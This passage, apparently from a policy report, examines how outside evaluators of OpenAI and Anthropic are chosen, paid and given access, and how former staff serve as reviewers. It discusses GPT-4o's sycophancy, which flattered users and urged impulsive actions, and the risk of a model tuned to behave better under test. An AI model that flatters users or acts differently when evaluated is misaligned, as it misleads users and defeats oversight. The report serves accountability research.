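Goodfire will analyse the models' internal values, the kind of access that Casper and colleagues thought black-box auditors most lacked. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish findings, but on this description it is closer to a specialist supplier than a third-party auditor.

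Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. They can also study many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve each team member, and it pays for computing and equipment but not for the work.

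| Term | What an employee-like arrangement would mean, following Charnock and colleagues | What Transluce has |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | The same as staff who do comparable work | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Further requests | Granted unless the company has a specific reason to refuse | OpenAI decides |
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks |
| Unreleased models | Within the scope of detailed public reports | At least one to test, but no published results |
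| Serious disagreements | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body | OpenAI executives and the board's safety committee |

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so readers should at least be able to see the gaps. The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is more serious. If Transluce found that an unreleased model posed a danger like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the board's safety committee, which will receive the complete report, but not the public.

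OpenAI presented the November programme as fulfilling commitments it made under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The terms largely support the complaint researchers made to NPR. In OpenAI's defence, it has called the programme a first phase, and Anthropic also began with a small pilot. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. As of early December 2026, OpenAI has not given these evaluators the access Altman pledged.

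None of the four November agreements covers bias. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that bias researchers may not need to work on site at OpenAI. A large allowance of queries to the real chat product and some data on how people use it would probably help them more.

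## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor's independence depends on who pays the auditor, who chooses it, who decides what it examines, and who can end the work. Transluce, for example, takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can turn down its requests for more access.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can end the work |
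|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team with ordinary subscriptions | The team | The team's funders | The team | The company, by closing the accounts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Both, with OpenAI approving each person | Transluce's funders, apart from computing and equipment | Both, with OpenAI deciding on extra access | OpenAI, by withdrawing access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Both, by agreement | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |
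| "Skilled person" review of a British financial firm | The regulator or the firm | The firm | The regulator | The regulator |

A company can pay for a review without controlling it. In Britain, the financial regulator can order a bank to undergo a review at the bank's own expense, and the bank can't cancel it when the findings start to look bad. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a possible model for AI.

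AI companies can cancel their arrangements with outside evaluators. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That is a fair objection to the comparison, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But SE Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check at all seems too strong, because Anthropic would damage its reputation by throwing out evaluators it had publicly invited. That risk protects METR only while people are paying attention, though, and it doesn't help an evaluator whose contract runs out.

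Control over scope is harder for readers to notice, because a report on biological weapons looks complete even if the auditor was not allowed to test for anything else. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and treats them as a supplement to the developer's internal ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A court had required yearly environmental audits there since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution.

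Plants and auditors said that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all. Yet the rules already looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could examine the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

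The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
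3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Towards the end, the agency also took readings at some of the plants still under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system, the share was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so the new system did more than bring in more honest firms.

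The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the plants expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports and to act on them. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which would explain why those plants cut the most.

Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, or whether central payment would work without the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but it came from comparisons outside the randomised design.

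The changes might work better together. Suppose a false report wins an auditor $100,000 in repeat business, and checks catch one false report in five. Lying is profitable unless getting caught costs the auditor more than $500,000. If someone else assigns the clients, a false report brings in no repeat business, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

### What would carry over to AI

A body outside the AI companies could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them and pay them a flat fee. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where many firms could take the same standard readings. Few organisations can test whether a model helps people make viruses or undermines its own monitoring, so there might be only two or three to choose from.

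The biggest difference is in the repeat readings. Pollution is a physical quantity with a legal limit, and an inspector can return to the same place and measure it again cheaply. Some AI audits come close. A second team could rerun Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring audit, as long as the company still offered the same version of the model. But no instrument can measure whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. Repeating METR's exercise from March 2026 would take another three weeks of a scarce specialist's time, and the second specialist might find different weaknesses even if the first had been honest.

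Where repeating an audit is too expensive, someone could plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind. Kalkar and colleagues want to mix unmarked simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work, an idea they take from forensic laboratory testing. An overseer might give an auditor a model with a hidden objective, as in the exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite. Such a test would catch both incompetence and dishonesty, but only for the kinds of fault people know how to plant.

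Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power, so better reports on AI might not improve behaviour as much.

The problem in Gujarat was also unusually crude, since auditors there made up results. AI evaluators could favour a developer without doing that, by choosing gentler tests or softening a conclusion. Credit ratings are a closer comparison because they involve judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. The study wasn't an experiment, but it also suggests that being paid by the company under review can bias the result.

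### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. They set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. An AI company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
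2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to reach the board directly, and companies should redact only for a few specified reasons and within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that will continue after such findings.
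5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms for an evaluation. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it, and METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The signatories accept that AEF-1 is only a start. Some of them run organisations that would compete with commercial firms for this work, so they have an interest in strict rules about business ties.

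The letter forbids payment that depends on the findings, but it doesn't forbid a company to choose its evaluator and pay a fixed fee. The Gujarat evidence is strongest on this point. An auditor on a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract for reporting bad results. The fourth condition would help if it led to secure funding from a source other than the company, but the signatories don't say where that money would come from.

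### Three evaluators compared with the letter

Transluce does well on the first condition, since it takes no fee and OpenAI doesn't own it. It does worse on access and openness, because the terms it accepted in November restrict both more than the letter allows. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter two months earlier. A nonprofit that refuses money can still have little power to bargain over terms, because the company controls something the nonprofit needs for its work.

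An evaluator that charges no fee needs other funding. A proposal in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for AI assessments as unpredictable and too small. An evaluator that depends on donors may also worry about displeasing them, although a donor with no shares in OpenAI has less reason to want a favourable report.

Accenture has the opposite strengths. It is large enough to hire many evaluators, and it knows how businesses use AI. Anthropic announced the partnership on the same day as the open letter. Accenture plainly fails the letter's test on other business, because it has several other ties to Anthropic. According to TechInformed, the two companies had already set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic described joint work for customers in health care and government. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding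 its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

If Accenture's evaluators found a fault that made hospitals drop Claude, Accenture's consultants would lose work too. That could influence a report even without any threat from Anthropic. The evaluators might resist the pressure, particularly because Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, but a reader of their report can't tell whether they did.

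Anthropic's own test is that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they examine. Accenture probably passes the financial part. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, and Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion over five years. Even if all of that went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. The operational part is less clear, because tens of thousands of Accenture's developers are due to use Claude Code. Accenture also has a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), which makes it less reliant on Anthropic but gives it a stake in the success of both companies.

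Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but it acknowledged this weakness in the same announcement, saying that the money should come from a shared pool or from government. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Stanciuc also notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators must report. For now, Accenture is best described as a second-party auditor, whose work can be useful to Anthropic but gives the public little independent assurance.

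An evaluator may also sell the company a way to fix the problems it finds. Kalkar and colleagues would ban this, following the American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The ban is sensible because an evaluator that sells fixes has a reason to find faults it can fix and then declare them fixed. Goodfire comes closest to this position, since its work for OpenAI resembles a supplier's. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's evaluators, promotes a product called Watcher on its website. Selling Watcher to other customers would be compatible with the letter, but selling a lot of it to OpenAI would not.

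Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. It does so only in part, judged by who holds the powers in the table. Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture, pays one of them, and could end its arrangement with either, however much METR can see.

### Paying auditors without choosing them

Kalkar and colleagues propose to take both the choice of auditor and the payment away from AI companies. Their plan concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a state recognises to check AI systems against set criteria. It would work as follows:

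1. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for what kinds of work.
2. A law obliges AI companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation they need.
3. A separately governed fund administrator collects the fees, then selects, assigns and pays an IVO for each audit.
4. The IVO writes down its questions, methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins, and the oversight body checks that these are proportionate.
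5. If the company refuses to hand something over, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.

The companies and the IVOs would have no part in governing the fund. Some of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating audits and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. This reserve is the plan's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings.

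The main argument for the plan comes from credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings they didn't deserve. An AI company that can choose among evaluators can do the same after an unfavorable evaluation, even if every evaluator believes its own work is honest.

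Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the money works | Weakness as a model for AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| US accounting oversight board | Public companies must pay fees that fund the board | The fees fund supervision of auditors, whom companies still choose and pay |
| US drug approval | Drug companies pay fees towards the regulator's reviews | The reviewer is a government agency, which would need many AI specialists |
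| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta pays into an irrevocable trust | Meta decides whether to add more money |
| International Accord on garment factories | Brands pay into a common fund on a sliding scale | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers share the cost of research on air pollution | Funders need to be kept apart from those who judge the research |

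The accounting example supports the proposal less than it first appears to, because America's 2002 reforms created a body to inspect and fine auditors but still let companies hire their own. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The Gujarat experiment is therefore the better precedent for the central part of the proposal, though it covered only one kind of measurement.

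Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, is funded through a trust that started with $130 million over six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. Meta therefore can't easily dismiss a member for an unwelcome decision, but it can let the whole board run out of money.

The proposal in Tech Policy Press has a similar weakness. Frontier companies would pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first capital. The fund could start without a new law, and no single company would pay its own evaluator. But companies that dislike the results could leave, and the Forum represents the companies being assessed.

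A compulsory fund would have problems too. Evaluators would depend on the administrator for work instead of on the companies, so a weak or politically pressured administrator could damage every audit. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this risk by having a publicly accountable body approve the budget and by having the accounts audited every year. Their plan also needs several new institutions and enough qualified evaluators to give the administrator a real choice. The case for a compulsory fund still seems strong, because the present arrangement repeats the feature that most clearly failed in credit ratings and in Gujarat.

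### Whose questions embedded evaluators answer

Independent funding would not settle what auditors should look for. Kalkar and colleagues argue that embedded evaluation mainly serves developers. Frontier companies largely decide what outsiders examine and what counts as good evidence, and the results help those companies judge their own models and safeguards. If this becomes the usual meaning of independent evaluation, the field may get very good at answering developers' questions but still do a poor job of telling an employer whether a hiring tool is fair.

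They see the same narrowness in the focus on catastrophe. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government act only over an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A product that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall far below that threshold. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) makes the related argument that people choose which dangers to name and measure, and that treating risk as a technical property of models pushes aside questions about rights and remedies.

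Assessing everyday harms also requires information that a developer may not have. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent audit. The employer has the evidence about who got an interview but may know little about how the model works. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own automated system and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records.

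Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest, since they work for organisations in the evaluation field that could benefit from a broader market. But OpenAI's November agreements fit their description, because all four leave out bias.

Those who favour embedding evaluators reply that some dangers, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, arise inside the company, and outsiders can't examine them without its cooperation. Apollo Research writes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that public assessments of how companies develop frontier AI are urgently needed. It also accepts that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

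This reply justifies giving evaluators access, but not letting companies control the questions. Kalkar and colleagues themselves want IVOs to see training data and internal records and to interview staff. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's four authors, also signed the September letter calling for embedded evaluators as a complement to wider outside scrutiny. The disagreement is about who sets the agenda and how to divide a small number of evaluators between rare catastrophes and common harms.

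A fund administrator could send its own team to work inside OpenAI or Anthropic, much as bank regulators place examiners inside banks. It could also pay a different team to study what happens when employers and public agencies use the same models. That team could begin with any employer willing to share its records, but the team inside the AI companies would need a law requiring those companies to admit it.

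## Former staff as reviewers

Few people know how OpenAI or Anthropic decides that a model is ready to launch, and nearly all of them work there or used to. Those who have left are an obvious source of auditors, who are in short supply. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, points out that auditing AI takes technical and policy knowledge, and that AI companies often lure away the people who have it. But former staff may still own shares in their old company, be obliged to keep quiet about it, or resent it.

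### Four kinds of work

Former employees review AI companies in several ways, and some of this work depends much less on inside knowledge than readers might assume.

| Work | What comes from inside knowledge | What any outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing public products | A sense of which tests the company should have run | Write prompts, run them and count the answers |
| Founding or joining an evaluation body | Knowing which records to request and whom to ask | Run the tests, once the company grants access |
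| Writing audit standards | Knowing which rules a company could satisfy on paper alone | Adapt rules from accounting or aviation |
| Giving evidence about company practice | First-hand memory of what people did | Compare charters, policies and public statements |

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and then on alignment at OpenAI. METR began as a project inside another nonprofit and became independent in 2023. Its *Frontier Risk Report* covered both of Barnes's former employers, but by then most of what METR knew about them probably came from its own tests, documents and interviews. Her past is more likely to have helped at the start, when METR was new and had to persuade companies to let it test their models.

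Irene Solaiman, whose paper on model release sets out a scale of options from fully closed to fully open, gained relevant experience at OpenAI, working on policy and social impact, including the staged release of GPT-2. Solaiman later led policy work at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and benefits when developers publish them, so the move replaced one possible conflict of interest with another.

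Former staff sometimes give evidence that doesn't draw on what they saw at the company. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, opposed OpenAI's plan to move control from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Former OpenAI employees signed it alongside legal experts and nonprofits. Its main argument is based on the purpose stated in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which are public. The former employees' signatures made the letter more credible but may not have added facts to it.

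In 2026 a group of former AI company staff warned investors in SpaceX about "unpriced risks" from the safety record of xAI, which SpaceX had bought. According to an article reproduced by Encode AI, the warning was co-written by Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that Steven Adler and Page Hedley founded after working at OpenAI. Their experience there may have taught them what a careful company does, but it gave them no inside knowledge of xAI. Anyone who still held OpenAI shares could also have a conflict of interest, since they might gain from a competitor's difficulties.

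### Steven Adler's tests of ChatGPT

At OpenAI, Adler led a team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, such as ChatGPT's ability to trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. He left in late 2024. The following April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a term that covers more than compliments. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Adler (2025) wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI hadn't caught this before launch because it hadn't run the right tests.

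Adler knew from experience what a testing team could have done, but his criticism centred on OpenAI's public admission that it had no pre-launch evaluation tracking sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the same admission without needing a source inside the company. Adler also asked whether the results of such a test would have shown OpenAI what to do if it had run one.

Adler then tested ChatGPT himself, less than two weeks after OpenAI began to withdraw the update. In his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that people were a long way from making AI behave.

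A sycophancy test can produce odd results even after a company has fixed the obvious fault. Suppose a tester writes 200 questions on which reasonable people disagree, and asks each one in two separate conversations. In the first, the user says they favour answer A, and in the second, answer B. The tester calculates how often the model chooses A in each case and subtracts the second share from the first. A score of 0 means the user's opinion made no difference overall, 1 means the model always agreed with the user, and −1 means it always disagreed.

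If the model chooses A for 80% of the users who favour A and 30% of those who favour B, it scores 0.5. After a clumsy fix, the shares might be 35% and 65%, for a score of −0.3. With 200 questions, chance could move the score by only about 0.1 either way, so the change is real. The model no longer flatters users, but their opinions still change its answers, now in the opposite direction. A company that measured only how often its chatbot agreed with users would report that the fix had succeeded.

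Averages can also hide the problem. A model that scores 0.4 on politics and −0.4 on matters of taste would score 0 on an equal mix of the two. Timoneda's conversations about abortion, climate change and pizza show why testers need to report each topic separately.

Before running his tests, Adler told Fortune (2025) that the updated model had departed from OpenAI's published description of how it should behave, and that a fix might only hide the flattery. A model trained to stop giving obvious compliments may still tell users what they want to hear in less obvious ways.

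None of these tests required special access. *Steven Adler*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, notes that many of his team's evaluations at OpenAI are open-source, so outsiders can see how they worked and reuse them. Timoneda and Törnberg and Schimmel later ran much larger studies of how far models adjust their answers to suit their users, without using OpenAI's internal systems.

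Once OpenAI had replaced the flattering model, outsiders could no longer test it. The most direct way to tell whether a fix worked is to put the same questions to the old and repaired models, and only the company could still do that. Former employees can't run this comparison either, despite their inside knowledge, because they lose access to the company's systems when they leave.

The results of any such test also apply only to the channel and date tested, as the Princeton team's conversations with ChatGPT showed. Adler's tests are therefore useful mainly as an early check on whether a claimed fix worked. They can't establish how ChatGPT behaved a few months later, even though a former employee ran them.

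### Miles Brundage and AVERI

Brundage took a different route, from advising OpenAI's leaders to writing standards for auditors. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he says he spent more than six years at the company. He started as a research scientist, became head of policy research and finished as senior adviser on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

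He said he left in October 2024 partly because he had too little time for research he thought important, and because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive, although he considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the policy. He also wanted to be less biased, as he thought it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He believed outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest.

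In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies and helps develop standards for them. He mainly argued that companies "write their own rules" about outside testing, so customers and governments have to trust what they report. He compared AI with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries independent laboratories test for fire risk before sale. The paper that proposed AI Assurance Levels appeared with the launch.

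AVERI doesn't carry out audits. Brundage told Kahn that it was a think tank and was not trying to win large companies as customers. He expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new ones, to do the auditing. This removes one of the conflicts of interest that harmed the audits in Gujarat, since AVERI has no audit contract to lose if it proposes a strict standard. But AVERI doesn't itself provide assurance about any particular model, because an auditing firm has to apply the standard and the company has to give that firm access.

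Guidelight has chosen a broader role. MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)* describes a Guidelight researcher who works on both standards and assessments. An organisation that does both learns quickly which of its rules are impractical. But it may hesitate to admit that a standard it wrote misses something important, so a different organisation should sometimes assess the same company.

When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. At the planned rate of spending, the $7.5 million would last just under 14 months. AVERI sells nothing to AI companies, but like any nonprofit, it has to keep its donors willing to give.

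Kahn's list of AVERI's funders includes no frontier AI companies, but it does include some of their current and former non-executive employees. Excluding executives stops the people who make release decisions from funding the standards that would be used to judge those decisions. AVERI still has some financial tie to the companies, because many employees own shares. This would hardly matter if employees' donations were few and small, but it would be a problem if AVERI's budget depended on them.

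Some of AVERI's funders have an interest in more auditing. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI and writes standards, and Brundage said the insurer sees auditing as a way to check whether companies comply with those standards. Fathom, another funder, campaigns for states to recognise independent verification organisations. These interests are opposed to those of an AI company that wants fewer inspections, but they could still lead AVERI to recommend an audit where a cheaper check would do.

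Brundage's past work at OpenAI creates another difficulty, which would remain even if he had no shares or friends there. His teams started the company's outside red teaming programme and led work on its first several system cards. If AVERI set a standard for either practice, it would partly be judging something he helped build. He may know its faults better than anyone, or he may be attached to it. Other specialists should write the first critical review of any such standard.

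In Rozenshtein and Brundage's *Scaling Laws* (2026), a podcast episode, Brundage discussed the tension between staying close to the industry and staying independent of it. He also argued for auditing companies rather than single models, partly because of what he calls the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An auditor who examines only a finished model might not notice that the company prepared it specially for the test. Former AI laboratory staff may be quicker to think of ways a company could do this.

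### The case for inside knowledge

The argument for using former staff as reviewers runs roughly as follows:

1. They know which tests exist, so they notice when a company leaves one out.
2. They know how launch decisions happen, including who can delay a release and who can overrule an objection.
3. They know where a company's published documents are likely to mislead.
4. Companies rarely give outsiders this knowledge.
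5. Audits and standards are therefore better when former staff help to design them.

Some evidence supports the first premise. In April 2025 Adler published a post urging AI companies to monitor how they use their own models internally, because those models were helping to secure the systems they ran on. The Hugging Face break-in happened more than a year later. Adler didn't predict that incident, and other researchers had similar concerns, but he had publicly identified the right area to monitor.

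Former employees' inside knowledge goes out of date quickly. Brundage expected to lose access to information about the state of the art when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote at the time that there was no large gap between what laboratories had and what the public could use. That may have been true then, but unreleased models caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026, and anyone still relying on his statement that year would have underestimated the importance of testing them.

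Former staff who watched a team finish its safety checks under a launch deadline probably still understand that pressure three years later, even if the company has replaced every test. It would therefore be reasonable to trust them more on how AI companies behave than on what the companies' latest models can do.

Confidentiality weakens the second premise. A former employee may know who overruled whom before a launch but be unable to say so publicly. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that he had told OpenAI's executives and board what the gaps were. His post gives few of the details behind that judgment.

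Auditors can partly avoid this problem. A former employee who can't describe a particular meeting may be free to explain, in general terms, that companies usually keep minutes of launch reviews. The auditor can then ask the company for the minutes under a separate agreement. This works only if the company agrees to provide them, so former staff are most useful to an auditor who already has good access.

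The third premise is easiest to test, because others can read the same documents. After OpenAI published its account of the sycophancy failure, Ryan Lowe, who used to work there, picked out a detail most readers would have passed over. In a comment that *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes, Lowe noted that OpenAI had for the first time added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

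But Lowe's point depended on understanding how companies train models from human feedback, and many academics understand that too. Charnock and colleagues spotted the vague promises of outside testing in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks by reading the documents closely. The third premise is therefore a reason for an auditor to hire an expert reader, though not necessarily a former employee of the company.

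Together, the premises support using former staff to suggest questions and review draft standards, but they don't show that a former employee should sign the audit.

### Shares, friendships and grievances

Share ownership is the easiest conflict of interest to measure. If a reviewer still owns $2 million of stock in the company under review, a finding that lowers the stock's value by 1% would cost the reviewer $20,000, and one serious enough to lower it by 20% would cost $400,000. The financial incentive to soften a report is therefore strongest when the finding is most serious. A spouse's shares create much the same incentive.

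Selling the shares removes this conflict, but that can be difficult when the company is private and controls when people may sell. Anthropic's ban on equity for its evaluators is therefore a good rule. If reviewers only had to disclose their shares, readers would have to guess how much the money had influenced the review.

Friendships are harder to deal with than financial holdings, which a reviewer can sell. A reviewer may hesitate to blame a safety team they once worked with, or may accept a trusted former colleague's explanation too readily. Reviewers can also be biased against people they disliked. A former employee who lost an argument about a launch has a personal reason to show that the launch was a mistake.

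A former employee's grievance can distort a review as much as loyalty can, but it doesn't make a claim false. If an angry former employee produces a log showing that the company skipped a test, the log is still evidence. The anger matters more when the evidence is one person's impression of a manager's motives. Reviewers who become well known as critics also have reputations to protect, which can make it awkward for them to report that a company did something well.

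People also move from evaluation organisations to AI companies. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before rejoining OpenAI in 2025, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either of them favoured OpenAI while working as an evaluator. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason to avoid offending it, and a higher salary makes that reason stronger.

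### What exit agreements allowed people to say

Until 2024, some former OpenAI staff couldn't criticise the company without risking a great deal of money. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Under the exit documents, employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

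Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. He said he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people can afford to do that, so for years the public couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied with OpenAI or because they had signed an agreement.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and said he was embarrassed that the provision existed. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, unless the promises were mutual, and said it would remove such terms from its standard exit papers.

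This was a substantial retreat, and it made later public criticism by people such as Adler much less risky, because a non-disparagement term forbids criticism even when every fact in it is public. It didn't release anyone from confidentiality agreements, which forbid sharing protected facts even in praise. After May 2024 a former employee could say that OpenAI's testing was poor, but could not necessarily publish the test results to support this.

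An organisation that hires an AI company's former employee to review that company should ask them to state plainly any restrictions they are still under. Readers can't see the details of a confidential agreement, but they can at least learn that it exists and which subjects it covers.

### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and replication

Disclosure, such as Jack Clark's note in the CLIP study, is the easiest remedy. When a former employee tests a public chatbot, a few lines about past jobs, shares and exit agreements are probably enough, because readers can discount the conclusions and check the tests themselves.

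Disclosures of financial interests are less adequate for an audit that relies on secret documents. Suppose a reviewer announces that she owns $2 million of OpenAI stock and then reports that OpenAI's confidential monitoring logs contain nothing alarming. Readers know about her conflict of interest, but they can't check the logs to see whether it affected her report. She should have sold the shares or let someone else do the audit.

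A cooling-off period bars someone from reviewing a former employer, or from joining a company they have audited, for a set time. Accounting already has a version of this. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an audit firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.

A waiting period before former AI company staff can audit their old employer weakens friendships there, but it also makes their knowledge obsolete. With a two-year wait, a person who left OpenAI in late 2024 could not have audited it until late 2026, and most of the models and tests that person knew would have been replaced by then. The wait also would not reduce the financial interest of someone who kept their shares, unless the share price fell.

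Cooling-off periods seem best suited to people who lead an audit or approve its conclusions. It would have been a mistake to stop Adler from testing ChatGPT with prompts anyone could use, or to stop Brundage from proposing standards anyone could criticise. Former staff can also advise an audit team during the waiting period, as long as someone without their ties decides which findings go into the report.

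Replication helps most with the first kind of work. If Adler publishes his prompts, the date, the model's name and the full answers, a critic can repeat the test the same week and see whether his history with OpenAI affected the count. A second team should also use some questions of its own, because a biased reviewer might run tests honestly but choose ones that happen to favour one conclusion.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check testimony about a private conversation by repeating the conversation, and few people can repeat three weeks spent inside a company. Such testimony needs support from emails, written policies or other witnesses.

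### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the incident from outside. Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

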